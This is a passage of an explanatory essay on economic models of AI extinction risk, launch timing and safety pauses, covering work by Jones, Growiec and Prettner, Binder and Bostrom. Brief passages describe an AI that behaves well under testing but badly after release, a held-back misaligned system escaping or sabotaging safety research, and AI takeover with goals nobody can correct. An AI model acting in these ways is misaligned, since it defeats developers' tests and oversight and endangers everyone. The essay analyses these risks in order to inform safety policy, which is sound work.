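People remember the one-in-three figure, but it is very sensitive to the model's assumptions. Doubling the yearly risk from 1% to 2% cuts the AI's best run from 40 years to none, and no survey of experts can tell those two risks apart. The figure also assumes that nothing grows while the AI is off, and a 1% yearly risk of extinction looks much worse when the alternative is ordinary growth than when it is stagnation. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden's summary and extension for non-economists, lets the economy grow at 2% a year without AI and spreads the risk over time. With γ just above 1, the best run falls from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2, the planner never switches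 the AI on.

Rich and poor people should also disagree about how much risk to accept. By the same formula, with γ at 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption to someone living on half the American average. If the yearly risk were 2%, the average American would want no AI at all, while this person would want it to run for about five years, at a total risk of about 10%. Jones told SIEPR that poorer countries might tolerate more risk from AI than rich ones, and that the entrepreneurs who design it might tolerate more than the average person.

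Jones's calculations, however, assume that everyone consumes as much as the average American, and the formula doesn't work for the very poor. With γ at 2, the value of life falls to zero at one-seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Many people live on less than that and do not regard their lives as worthless.

### Why even infinite consumption justifies little risk

In Jones's other model, the planner decides once whether to launch AI, rather than choosing how long to run it. If the planner launches, everyone dies at once with probability δ. If they survive, AI raises growth permanently. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The planner discounts the future at 2% a year, with 1% for mortality and 1% for impatience, after an allowance for births.

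When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. With γ at 2, a year of life at c times today's consumption has a utility of 7 − 1/c, so the ceiling is 7. Utility is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles and 6.9 if it rises tenfold. Some writers expect AI to bring a singularity, in which growth becomes so fast that consumption grows toward infinity. Even if that happened on the day of the launch, the utility of a year of life would rise only from 6 to 7.

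If the economy would otherwise stand still, the planner would weigh a certain 6 against a chance of 7. The two are equal when the chance of survival is 6/7, so the cutoff would be 1/7, or about 14%. But ordinary growth also brings people closer to the ceiling. At 2% growth, the shortfall of 1/c shrinks by 2% a year. Summed over all future years and discounted at 2%, it comes to 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, compared with 1/0.02 = 50 in a stagnant economy. Ordinary growth would therefore provide half the gain from infinite consumption anyway, which lowers the cutoff to 1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14, or about 7%.

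For any γ above 1, the formula is

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r),

where δ* is the cutoff, g₀ is growth without AI and r is the planner's overall discount rate. With γ at 3, it gives 1/13 × 1/3, or 2.6%. If AI raises growth to 10% a year and not to infinity, the cutoffs are 4.9% for a γ of 2 and 1.9% for a γ of 3. Jones remarked to SIEPR that 10% growth would be "just as good as a singularity", which is roughly true once utility has a ceiling.

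The table gives the cutoffs from Jones's working paper, including those for an AI that also halves mortality.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is a good reason to doubt log utility for gambles of this size. But γ could still lie between 1 and 2. At 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about 10% for an AI that brings 10% growth. This matches the median answer in the latest AI Impacts survey, so a modest change in γ could change whether the planner should launch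 the AI.

The cutoff also depends on how much AI raises growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast from economists is only 3.5% growth if AI progresses rapidly. At that rate, the cutoff for a γ of 2 drops from 4.9% to about 2%.

Invention may raise the ceiling. Houlden relays an argument by the economist Philip Trammell that someone with unlimited wealth today can live better than someone with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago, because there are more things to buy. If an AI that brought infinite consumption also raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the cutoff for a γ of 2 would rise from 7% to 19%, but nobody knows how to estimate such a change. The low cutoffs assume that more money can barely improve a rich person's life, which is plausible if it buys another television but less so if it buys things nobody has invented yet.

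### Why longer lives change the answer

Halving mortality raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 29% when γ is 2 and growth is 10%. The value of extra consumption has a ceiling, but the value of extra years of life does not, because each year is worth about as much as the one before. Jones says that mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". Someone who wants to go on living cares about the total chance of dying, whether from cancer or AI.

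When mortality falls from 1% to 0.5% a year, the planner's overall discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. The discounted total of future life rises by a third, from 1/0.02 = 50 years to 1/0.015, or about 67. Even if nobody became richer, the planner would accept a survival chance as low as 50/67, or 75%, in exchange for this longer life, which means an extinction risk of about 25%. Faster growth raises the acceptable risk by another four percentage points.

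The assumed improvement is enormous, since halving a constant mortality of 1% a year raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel associates rapid progress with only ten more years. If life expectancy rises from 100 to 110 years in Jones's formula, the cutoff for a γ of 2 and 10% growth is about 9%, nearly double the figure for growth alone but far below 29%.

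Jones also assumes that without AI, consumption would grow at 2% a year but mortality would never fall. If ordinary research would instead halve mortality after 50 years, AI would bring that improvement 50 years early, and the 29% cutoff would fall to about 20%.

The working paper's formula uses only the difference between birth and death rates, so an AI that raised the birth rate by half a percentage point would justify the same 29% risk as one that halved mortality, even though it wouldn't lengthen anyone's life. Much of the apparent value of longer lives could therefore come from having more people. A later version of the model, which Houlden explains, avoids this by adding up the lifetimes of successive generations. If people discount their own later years at 1% and AI doubles their lifespan, the cutoff under a singularity is still about 25%. Longer lives can therefore justify a high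 cutoff even after this correction, provided that AI really does double lifespans.

### Patience can push the cutoff either way

A commenter in the forum discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* objects that Jones neglects the vast future that extinction would prevent, and so overvalues risky options. Jones does consider this future by lowering the discount rate, which gives distant generations more weight. How this changes the highest extinction risk worth accepting depends on whether AI reduces mortality.

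If it doesn't, patience makes the planner more cautious. When the overall discount rate falls from 2% to 0.55%, the cutoff for infinite consumption with γ at 2 drops from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as the discount rate does. Ordinary growth would bring people close to the ceiling within a century or two, so a planner who cares equally about every century gains little from getting there early compared with what would be lost if extinction eliminated all the centuries that follow.

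If AI halves mortality, the same change raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%. The discount rate is then 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, so AI makes the discounted total of future life 11 times as large. Jones concedes that, with a fixed birth rate, lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. To show that a high cutoff doesn't depend on this, he considers a case with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, in which doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

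That example supports his claim that a patient planner could accept a large risk, but 50% is far below 91%. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives a figure of 25%, even when the planner weights future generations the same as the present one. The 91% also depends heavily on the assumption that medicine would never improve without AI. If ordinary research would halve mortality after 50 years, the figure falls to about 22%. This assumption matters more to a patient planner, who gives more weight to what happens decades from now.

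### What the cutoffs leave out

Jones's cutoffs compare launching now with never launching, so they don't show whether a delay would be better. A risk of 4%, for example, is below the 4.9% cutoff, so launching is better than giving up AI for good, but it may still be worse than launching in two years at a risk of 2%. Jones acknowledges that safety research might make it best to wait, and says his calculations apply once nobody can lower the risk any further. Houlden's extension also covers pauses, and Jones has since studied spending on safety.

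They also assume a single planner who shares the gains among everyone facing the risk. Suppose one country with 4% of the world's people launched the AI and kept all the extra growth. With γ at 2, its government would accept a 4.9% risk on behalf of its own citizens. A planner for the whole world, weighing the same gain against everybody's lives, would accept only about 0.2%. Jones's work on safety spending does not specify who would do the spending. Chevalier (2025) raises this related question in *Existential AI risk* and suggests that national governments are the natural candidates.

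In practice, Growiec and Prettner expect the decision to fall to a few political leaders and company heads, whose careers, they think, suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. Competition may also push these people into a gamble they would rather avoid. If so, a high cutoff for γ near 1 may be a better guide to what developers will do than to what most people would want.

The planner also treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equal to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person's risk of dying and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases. Jones notes that many people think extinction is worse, and that this view could lead to lower cutoffs. One reason for this view is that real populations can recover from losing a tenth of their people but not from extinction. His model leaves out this recovery because births are a fixed share of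 the population, so a population that loses a tenth of its people stays a tenth smaller forever. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in separate work on why people discount the future, find that having children can partly or fully offset individual mortality risk but not extinction risk. Taking this into account would weaken the case for accepting extinction risk in exchange for fewer cancer deaths, which is the trade that raises the cutoff to 29%.

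The launch model also assumes that all the danger comes on launch day, and that if humanity survives it, it is safe from AI for ever. If AI instead brought a small, permanent hazard, the tolerable risk would be much lower. With γ at 2 and growth of 10%, a planner who would accept a 4.9% risk on launch day would accept a lasting hazard of only about 0.1% a year. The planner would then need to know much more than whether a system is safe on the day of its release.

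### Catastrophes that come later

Growiec and Prettner build delayed catastrophe into *The Economics of p(doom)*, whose title uses the common shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. They split that probability into four parts. AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task arrives with probability p₁. It takes over the main decisions with probability p₂. Its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, there is still a probability p₄ that nobody can correct its goals when they later turn out to be wrong. The chance of catastrophe is therefore

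p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are one-half, this comes to 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%. Growiec and Prettner offer such numbers only as illustrations, since no one has asked experts for the four parts separately. The split is still useful, because two people can agree on 19% but disagree about all four probabilities behind it. Someone who thinks takeover is unlikely will want to keep people in charge, while someone who thinks it is inevitable will put all their effort into shaping the AI's goals.

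The second term in the formula covers AI that seems well designed at first. An AI might maximise a measure of human consumption that omits something essential, such as fresh water, and do no harm until it finds a way to produce everything else without fresh water. Pollution or psychological damage from very rapid growth might build up unnoticed. Or the AI might stop working after people come to depend on machines that only it could maintain.

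In this account, explosive growth requires an AI takeover, because human managers and officials would otherwise slow everything down. The planner therefore compares a world run by AI, growing at up to 30% a year or more, with a world without a takeover, growing at 1.75%. Growiec and Prettner expect advanced AI under human control to raise growth somewhat, but they leave that possibility out of the calculation. Including it would make the takeover look less attractive.

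The baseline assumes 30% growth, a 3% discount rate and a γ of 1.5. The planner accepts an immediate risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%. If extinction is certain to come eventually, the planner launches only if it is at least 196 years away. These thresholds are equivalent because, at a 3% discount rate, everything after year 196 makes up about 0.28% of the value of the future. If the risk keeps rising with consumption, the planner never launches. With log utility instead, the planner would accept an immediate risk of 45%.

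The 0.28% is far below anything in Jones's table, mostly because the two papers value life differently. Jones sets the height of the utility curve so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as it is for Americans. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed for survival. Their published cutoffs fit a starting consumption about 47,000 times that minimum, apparently because they measure yearly consumption in dollars against a minimum of one dollar. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, and people today already have more than 99% of the utility that any amount of wealth could give them, which leaves almost nothing for AI to add.

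If a year of life is worth six years of consumption and everything else stays the same, the cutoff rises from 0.28% to about 16%. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that only a nearly perfect AI is worth building. Jones's approach fails for the very poor, because it gives their lives no value. A planner for the whole world would need a curve that works for both an average American and a subsistence farmer, and neither curve does.

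Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption the planner would give up, every year forever, to make a risky AI safe. They use log utility here because with a higher γ the planner would either refuse to build the AI or give up nearly everything. At 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, and about 25% to remove a 1% risk at takeover and a further 1% risk of extinction 50 years later. Across all the growth and discount rates they try, the planner would give up at least 12% to remove those two smaller risks.

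This result is more robust than the 0.28%. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the 87.5% falls only to about 80%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. They are probably right, since they find that current spending is close to zero as a share of global output. But the percentages show only what complete safety would be worth to the planner, and how much to spend also depends on how much safety the money can buy.

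The sacrifices are also smaller than they sound, because the economy doubles about every two and a third years. With log utility, giving up 25% of consumption forever is about as bad for the planner as starting the boom one year late. Giving up 87.5% is about as bad as an eight-year delay. On these assumptions, a planner who could remove a 10% risk of extinction by waiting should be willing to wait up to eight years.

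## How long should development wait if waiting makes AI safer?

During a delay, safety research would lower the risk from AI a little each year, but people would go on dying and other dangers would remain. The best launch date is when the harm from waiting another year would equal the benefit. Researchers use timing models to try to find that date.

### When only humanity's survival counts

Damon Binder published the simplest model of this kind in 2021, and Bostrom lists it among the forerunners of his own. In the model, humanity has a constant chance δ each year of going extinct from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered disease. It can build a superintelligence at any time, which will permanently end these other risks if it is aligned and kill everyone if it isn't. The aim is to maximize the probability that humanity survives to build an aligned superintelligence, however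 long that takes.

Suppose the risk of a launch today is p₀, and safety work lowers it at a continuous rate r, so that after t years it is p = p₀e^(−rt). Humanity's chance of getting through is then e^(−δt) × (1 − p). Waiting slightly longer reduces the launch risk at the rate r × p. It also adds a chance δ that some other disaster strikes first, which matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is δ × (1 − p). The two are equal when the launch risk is

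p* = δ/(δ + r).

Humanity should wait until the launch risk falls to p*, then launch. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year and other dangers carry a risk of 0.1% a year, p* is about 1%. Starting from a launch risk of 20%, the wait would be 29 years. The wait would always be finite, because with any constant yearly risk of extinction, humanity would eventually go extinct if it never launched.

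A decision-maker who cares about the survival of something smaller than humanity, such as a country, will launch sooner. For example, a government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction in a nuclear war, and regards that as the end of everything it values, has a p* of about 9%. It would wait at a launch risk of 12%, but if a new safety technique cut the risk to 8%, it would launch. Even though the technique makes the AI safer, it could put the world in more danger by prompting a launch that would otherwise have been delayed.

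### From a 97% threshold to a launch date

Bostrom asks how long the people now alive can expect to live. Each of them faces a considerable risk of dying, even if humanity is unlikely to go extinct from causes other than AI.

He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. World life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, and he rounds the difference. With superintelligence, he assumes that medicine holds everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate the average person lives another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

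(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below 97%.

Like Jones's cutoffs, this threshold applies only if waiting for better odds is impossible. It also refers to the chance that people die. Bostrom adds that a misaligned AI might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher.

To find the best date, he uses the same falling launch risk as Binder. Let m₀ be the yearly mortality hazard before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5%, and let m₁ be the hazard after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%. If safety work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, the continuous rate is r = −ln(1 − g). The expected years of life from a launch at time t are

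E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is the time people live through before the launch. In the second, e^(−m₀t) is the chance that a person is still alive at the launch, 1 − p₀e^(−rt) is the chance that the launch succeeds, and 1/m₁ is the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. Otherwise, it is when the risk has fallen to p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). This is nearly the same as Binder's threshold, except that it uses a person's yearly chance of dying instead of humanity's. At 10% progress a year, replacing humanity's 0.1% with a person's 2.5% raises the acceptable risk from about 1% to 18.6%. Much of the disagreement about how long to wait could depend on which of these two hazards people have in mind.

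With progress of 10% a year, r is 0.105. If the launch risk today is below 18.6%, launching at once is best. At 20%, the best wait is 0.7 years, and at 50% it is 9.4 years.

In the 50% case, the first year of waiting lowers the risk from 50% to 45%, which is worth 70 expected years to each survivor (5% of 1,400). But each person has a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch and losing an even chance of 1,400 years, an expected loss of 17.5 years, so waiting is clearly better. Once the risk is down to 10%, another year removes only one percentage point. That is worth 14 years, while the expected loss from dying in the meantime is about 31, so people should already have launched by then.

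After the full 9.4-year wait, 21% of the people alive today have died. The rest face an 18.6% risk of catastrophe at launch, so even an "optimal" launch can be very dangerous. Waiting still gives a person alive today a 64% chance of reaching the long life, compared with 50% from launching immediately.

### Why fast and slow progress both favour an early launch

The table gives the best waits for different rates of progress, calculated from Bostrom's formula. They match his published results except in one cell. For progress of 1% a year and a launch risk of 95%, he prints 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.

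| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
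| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

When safety progress is very slow, 2.5% of the population dies during each year of waiting while the risk barely falls, so people may as well launch while they are still alive to benefit. When progress is very fast, waiting is well worth it, but the wait is short because the safety work is soon done. The longest waits are justified at rates in between. If launching immediately carries a 50% risk and safety work removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year, the best wait peaks at about 9.6 years, when that share is 7% or 8%.

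Pessimism about safety research is not by itself a reason to favour a long delay. On this model, someone who thinks the launch risk is 50% and that researchers remove only 1% of that risk each year should launch today. Most people who hold such views would find that conclusion absurd, with some reason, because the model counts only people now alive and values every extra year of life equally.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

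Discounting reduces the value of the long life that could follow a launch. At a discount rate of 3%, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about 33 years today, while the 40 years people would expect without a launch are worth about 18. The longer life is then less than twice as valuable, even though it is 35 times as long. This lowers the highest risk of catastrophe at which launching is better than never launching from 97% to 44%.

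The best launch date also moves later. The numerator in the formula for t* now includes the discount rate ρ, making it m₀ + ρ + r. If safety work removes 10% of the risk a year, the risk at which to launch falls from 18.6% to 15.1%, and the best wait from a starting risk of 50% grows from 9.4 years to 11.3. At 1% a year, the wait from the same starting risk grows far more, from zero to 29 years.

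Improving life after the launch has the opposite effect. If each year would be twice as good as a year now, still with 3% discounting, the wait from a 50% risk falls to 6.7 years. If it would be ten times as good, the wait is 4.1 years. However good life becomes, the risk threshold for launching at once cannot rise above (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + r), which is 34% here. If the benefit were unlimited, only the chance of getting it would matter, and above 34% risk, safety work improves that chance faster than death and discounting reduce it. The effect of discounting also reverses. When life after the launch would be much better than life now, a higher discount rate brings the launch forward, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

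The last adjustment is for risk aversion. Bostrom applies a γ of 0.26 to years of life, based on studies of how people value living longer. Jones's γ of 1 to 3 applies to consumption, so the two are not comparable. With the 3% discount rate and doubled quality of life unchanged, the optimal wait rises from 6.7 years to 8.4 if the initial risk of catastrophe is 50%. At an initial risk of 20%, it rises from zero to 1.1 years. Bostrom tries γ values from 0.15 to 0.35 and concludes that even substantial risk aversion does not radically change the results.

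That range seems too narrow to support the conclusion. Someone with a γ of 0.26 would refuse a 50% chance of death in exchange for a doubled lifespan but accept a 40% chance. A more cautious person might refuse anything above 19%, which corresponds to a γ of 0.7. Starting from a 20% risk, the wait for that person is about five years, compared with 1.1. Surveys of patients choosing between treatments may be a poor guide to how people would feel about a gamble this large.

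### Reaching the capability quickly, then pausing

Bostrom thinks the rate of safety progress depends on what researchers have to work on, rather than staying constant as assumed so far. Before advanced AI exists, they can study only its weaker predecessors. Once a finished system is running in the laboratory, they can test it directly, watch how it fails, and use it to help with the safety work. He expects a "safety windfall" at that point, followed by diminishing returns as the easier problems run out.

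In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system is finished, then 25% a year for one year, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The risk is 30% lower after the first 0.3 years and 48% lower a year later. At 10% a year, a reduction of 48% would take more than six years. Over the next five years, at 5% a year, the remaining risk falls by less than a quarter.

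This favours a short pause after the capability exists. If developers had a finished system today, with the slower of the two later rates, the best pause would be 3.6 months at an initial risk of 5%, 1.3 years at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years at 80% or more. With an initial risk of 50%, the risk would still be 26% after 1.3 years, but launching then would be best in the model because further waiting would reduce the risk too little to justify the delay.

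These pauses last 0.3, 1.3 and 6.3 years only because the assumed rate of progress drops at those points. If the windfall lasted three years, the best pause would often be three years. With different numbers, the principle would still be to wait while safety improves quickly and stop waiting when improvement slows.

The model can also support acceleration. Suppose the capability is five years away, safety work removes 10% of the risk each year until then, and the risk today is 20%. On the default schedule, developers reach the capability with a risk of 11.8%, pause for 3.6 months, and launch at 8.2%. If they could have the capability immediately, the best plan would be to pause for 1.3 years and launch at 10.5%. This would add 2.3 percentage points of risk but bring the launch forward by four years. If the initial risk were 80%, however, the best time to launch would be three years after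 the capability would have arrived by default.

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He does not present it as a policy and warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The case for reaching the capability quickly is weaker than the case for pausing late, which doesn't depend on arriving early. In the model, rushing loses only the safety work that would have happened on the way, and the windfall is the same size whenever developers arrive. But researchers who had five more years with weaker systems might know much better what to do with the finished one. Rushing could also leave less time to set up the inspections and agreements that would make a pause possible.

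### Tests in place of a date

A fixed launch date makes sense only if people know the risk in advance, and in Bostrom's last model they don't. The risk when the capability arrives could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, each equally likely. Every time safety work cuts the risk by a further fifth, developers test the system. It fails with a probability equal to its true risk at that moment, so a system with a 40% risk passes 60% of the time.

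A single test can change the risk estimate substantially. The average risk starts at 50%, and safety work lowers it to 40% by the first test, about ten weeks into the pause. Developers should then lower their estimate to 24% if the system passes or raise it to 64% if it fails. After each result, they decide whether to launch or keep working. The solution is therefore a policy (a rule for what to do after each possible sequence of results), and the launch date depends on the results.

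In the scenario with 5% annual progress after the windfall, a system that began with a 1% risk waits 1.4 years on average when developers can test it, and one that began at 50% waits 4.9 years. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If later progress is 10% a year, testing instead shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the average risk at launch, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing raises expected utility by about 3% in both cases, because developers can release safer systems early instead of delaying every system as long as a fairly dangerous one.

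The gain looks small because the assumed tests are rare and crude. They separate terrible systems from the rest but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The tests are also too reliable in one respect, because the chance of failing always equals the true risk. That assumption leaves out an AI that behaves well while its developers are watching and badly after release. Such a system could pass every test, and each pass would make developers more confident in it. A failed test also helps only if developers act on it, and Bostrom calls their willingness to do so crucial.

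### Fewer people die each year than the model assumes

A constant hazard of 2.5% gives the right average remaining life, 40 years, but too high a death rate in the early years of a delay. In a population of 8 billion, it implies 200 million deaths in the first year. Bostrom's count of daily deaths implies only 62 million, or 0.78% of the population. The formula overstates early deaths because most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now.

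With a death rate of 0.78% and everything else unchanged, the correction lowers the threshold for launching at once from a risk of 18.6% to 6.2%. If the risk starts at 10%, people should launch immediately under the original formula but wait roughly four years under the corrected one. If it starts at 50%, the wait would be almost 20 years if the death rate stayed at 0.78%. But the death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the true answer is between 9.4 and 20 years.

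Better medicine would justify an even longer pause. Bostrom considers a world in which mortality drops to that of a 20-year-old as soon as the capability exists, before anyone launches superintelligence. With a 3% discount rate and an initial risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a 1.5% discount rate, it grows to 14.9 years. He also notes that if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, a launch 50 years from now might be best, since most of them would live to see it. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's view that humanity should pursue other treatments first. But Bostrom doubts that near-superintelligent AI would lower death rates quickly, because trials and distribution take years, and he thinks a sudden change in mortality would more likely be an increase.

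### If the launch brings wealth more than long life

The 1,400 years are an assumption about how long people would live, on average, after a successful launch. If success instead adds 20 years, raising average remaining life from 40 to 60 years, the threshold for launching at once falls from 18.6% to 6.4% in the original formula. At a starting risk of 20%, the wait grows from eight months to almost eleven years. If success adds the ten years that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel associates with rapid progress, the threshold is 3.8%.

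Doubt about the 1,400 years matters less, at least without discounting. Suppose a successful launch has only a 10% chance of bringing them and otherwise leaves lifespans as they are. The expected life after success is still 176 years, and the threshold falls only to 14.8%, because a small chance of centuries is worth a lot to someone who values each century equally. With a 3% discount rate, the same doubt cuts the threshold from 15.1% to 2.5%. The case for launching early therefore holds up if people are unsure about life extension or discount the future, but not if they do both.

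If AI mainly makes people richer, the calculation looks more like Jones's. Houlden extends Jones's model to allow a pause before people switch the AI on. In one version, the AI raises growth to 30% a year and carries a 1% extinction risk for each year it runs. During the pause, the economy grows at 2% a year, and the yearly risk from the AI falls by about 10% for each year of waiting. The planner chooses how long to pause and how long to run the AI afterwards.

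In Houlden's first results, a pause was rarely worthwhile unless γ or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 Houlden announced that the code had settled on a local optimum, a choice better than its near neighbours but not the best overall, and that the corrected code finds worthwhile pauses the original missed. With γ at 2 and a discount rate of 2%, the best pause in the model as described is about 14 years. By then the AI's yearly risk has fallen to 0.25%. The planner runs it for about six years, at a total extinction risk of 1.5%, and consumption ends up eight times as high as today. Without a pause, the planner would run it for only 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2.4%, and consumption would double.

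The planner can be patient because the economy is growing anyway and extra consumption soon loses most of its value. For the same reason, the gain from pausing is small, about 1% of total welfare, and a pause of ten or twenty years is nearly as good as one of 14. The benefit of these long pauses also depends on someone doing the safety work. Houlden points out that pausing alone is unlikely to make AI safer and should come with investment in safety research.

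### Safety progress may not be steady

The answer depends more on r, the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, than on almost anything else, but nobody has measured it. At a launch risk of 50%, the original formula gives an optimal wait of zero if safety work removes 1% of the risk a year and 9.4 years if it removes 10%. Nobody can yet say which rate is closer. Measuring r would require knowing how likely a system that doesn't exist is to kill everyone, and how much that chance changed over a year.

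The smooth curve is also a strong assumption. It implies that going from a 50% risk to 45% takes as long as going from 10% to 9%. Alignment might instead depend on a single insight, so that the launch risk stays at 50% for years and then drops to 5%. On Bostrom's assumptions about lifespan, that insight would be worth waiting for even if it took 26 years. But someone who projected the recent trend forward would have launched at the start, because there would have been no progress until the insight arrived. The rule that slow progress favours an early launch holds when progress stays slow, so people who expect a long, hard research programme to succeed at the end can reasonably reject it.

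Waiting for a breakthrough that never comes is the opposite mistake, and many people would lose their chance of a longer life. A planner would have to judge from incomplete research whether the breakthrough was coming, which is harder than reading a rate off a graph.

### Holding back a finished system

In a late pause, a developer has a finished superintelligence, or something close to it, and does not release it. Bostrom thinks the most attractive version is one where the leading developer uses its lead to work on safety. This needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the current leader, whoever it is, is a few months ahead.

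On his own schedule, a three-month lead would remove about 26% of the launch risk, lowering a 20% risk to about 15%. The full 1.3-year wait that follows from the model would lower it to 10.5%, but the leader could complete it only if competitors stopped too. He suggests that if the United States and China were about equally advanced, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

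The model also treats a finished system as harmless until launch. During the pause, however, researchers would be running it, probing it and relying on it for help with safety work, which would give a misaligned AI opportunities to escape or sabotage the research. If keeping such a system carried a 2.5% yearly chance of killing everyone, each person's risk of dying during the pause would double. Bostrom calculates the effect of doubled mortality, but he attributes the increase to new weapons or wars that near-superintelligent AI might bring. In the scenario with 5% progress after the windfall and a starting risk of 20%, the doubling shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to under seven months. If developers cannot contain the system safely, stopping before they build it is safer, even though they would learn less.

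## Whose interests count, and how does that change the answer?

Bostrom's timing model calculates the best launch date for people now alive. Someone who cares about humanity's whole future can start from the same assumptions and reach a very different date. Suppose a launch today carries a 50% risk of killing everyone, safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, and other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction. Under Bostrom's formula, it is best to launch immediately. Under the formula in Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which counts only humanity's survival, it is best to wait 170 years. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is 9.4 years under Bostrom's formula and 38 years under Binder's.

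### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many lives are lost through delay if possible future people count as much as living ones. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, about 10²³ people could live there at once. If people live for about a century, or roughly 3 billion seconds, each second's delay in settling the supercluster means that more than ten trillion potential people never exist. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10³⁸ lives a century. On these numbers, speeding up technology even slightly seems to do more good than almost anything else anyone could do.

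Extinction would lose far more value than delay. Suppose the settled future lasts T years and each year has a value of v. A delay of d years loses d × v. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains 1% of the future's value, or 0.01 × T × v. The two are equal when d = 0.01 × T. Galaxies last for billions of years, and if T is just one billion, lowering the risk by one percentage point would make up for a delay of 10 million years. Population size affects only v, which cancels out, so the answer would be the same with a thousandth as many stars.

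By the same arithmetic, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in a billion. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should concentrate on reducing existential risk and let speed take care of itself. (Jones's planner also becomes more cautious as the discount rate falls, unless AI lengthens lives.)

The 10-million-year figure depends on the future being very long and on later years counting as much as earlier ones. If the settled civilisation faced a 0.1% chance of ending each year, it would last 1,000 years on average, and a one-percentage-point reduction in risk would be worth a delay of only ten years. A discount rate of 0.1% a year has the same effect, and a rate of 1% reduces the delay to one year. So someone who cares about future generations can still favour some haste if they expect humanity to remain in danger after it has superintelligence.

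Counting every possible person equally also has an implication that many people find repellent. With 10²³ people in a single generation of settlers, lowering the risk of extinction by one in ten trillion would outweigh 8 billion early deaths. Some supporters of acceleration reject the impersonal view for this reason. They think a moral theory that treats everyone now alive as negligible is mistaken, whatever the risk from AI turns out to be.

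### What happens if all progress comes a year early

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024) that whether a burst of faster progress leaves people better off for good depends on how human history ends. Economists usually assume the benefit is permanent. Ord draws a curve of how well life is going at each moment, and the area under it is the value of the future, an idea he develops further in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. Bringing all progress forward by a year moves the curve one year to the left.

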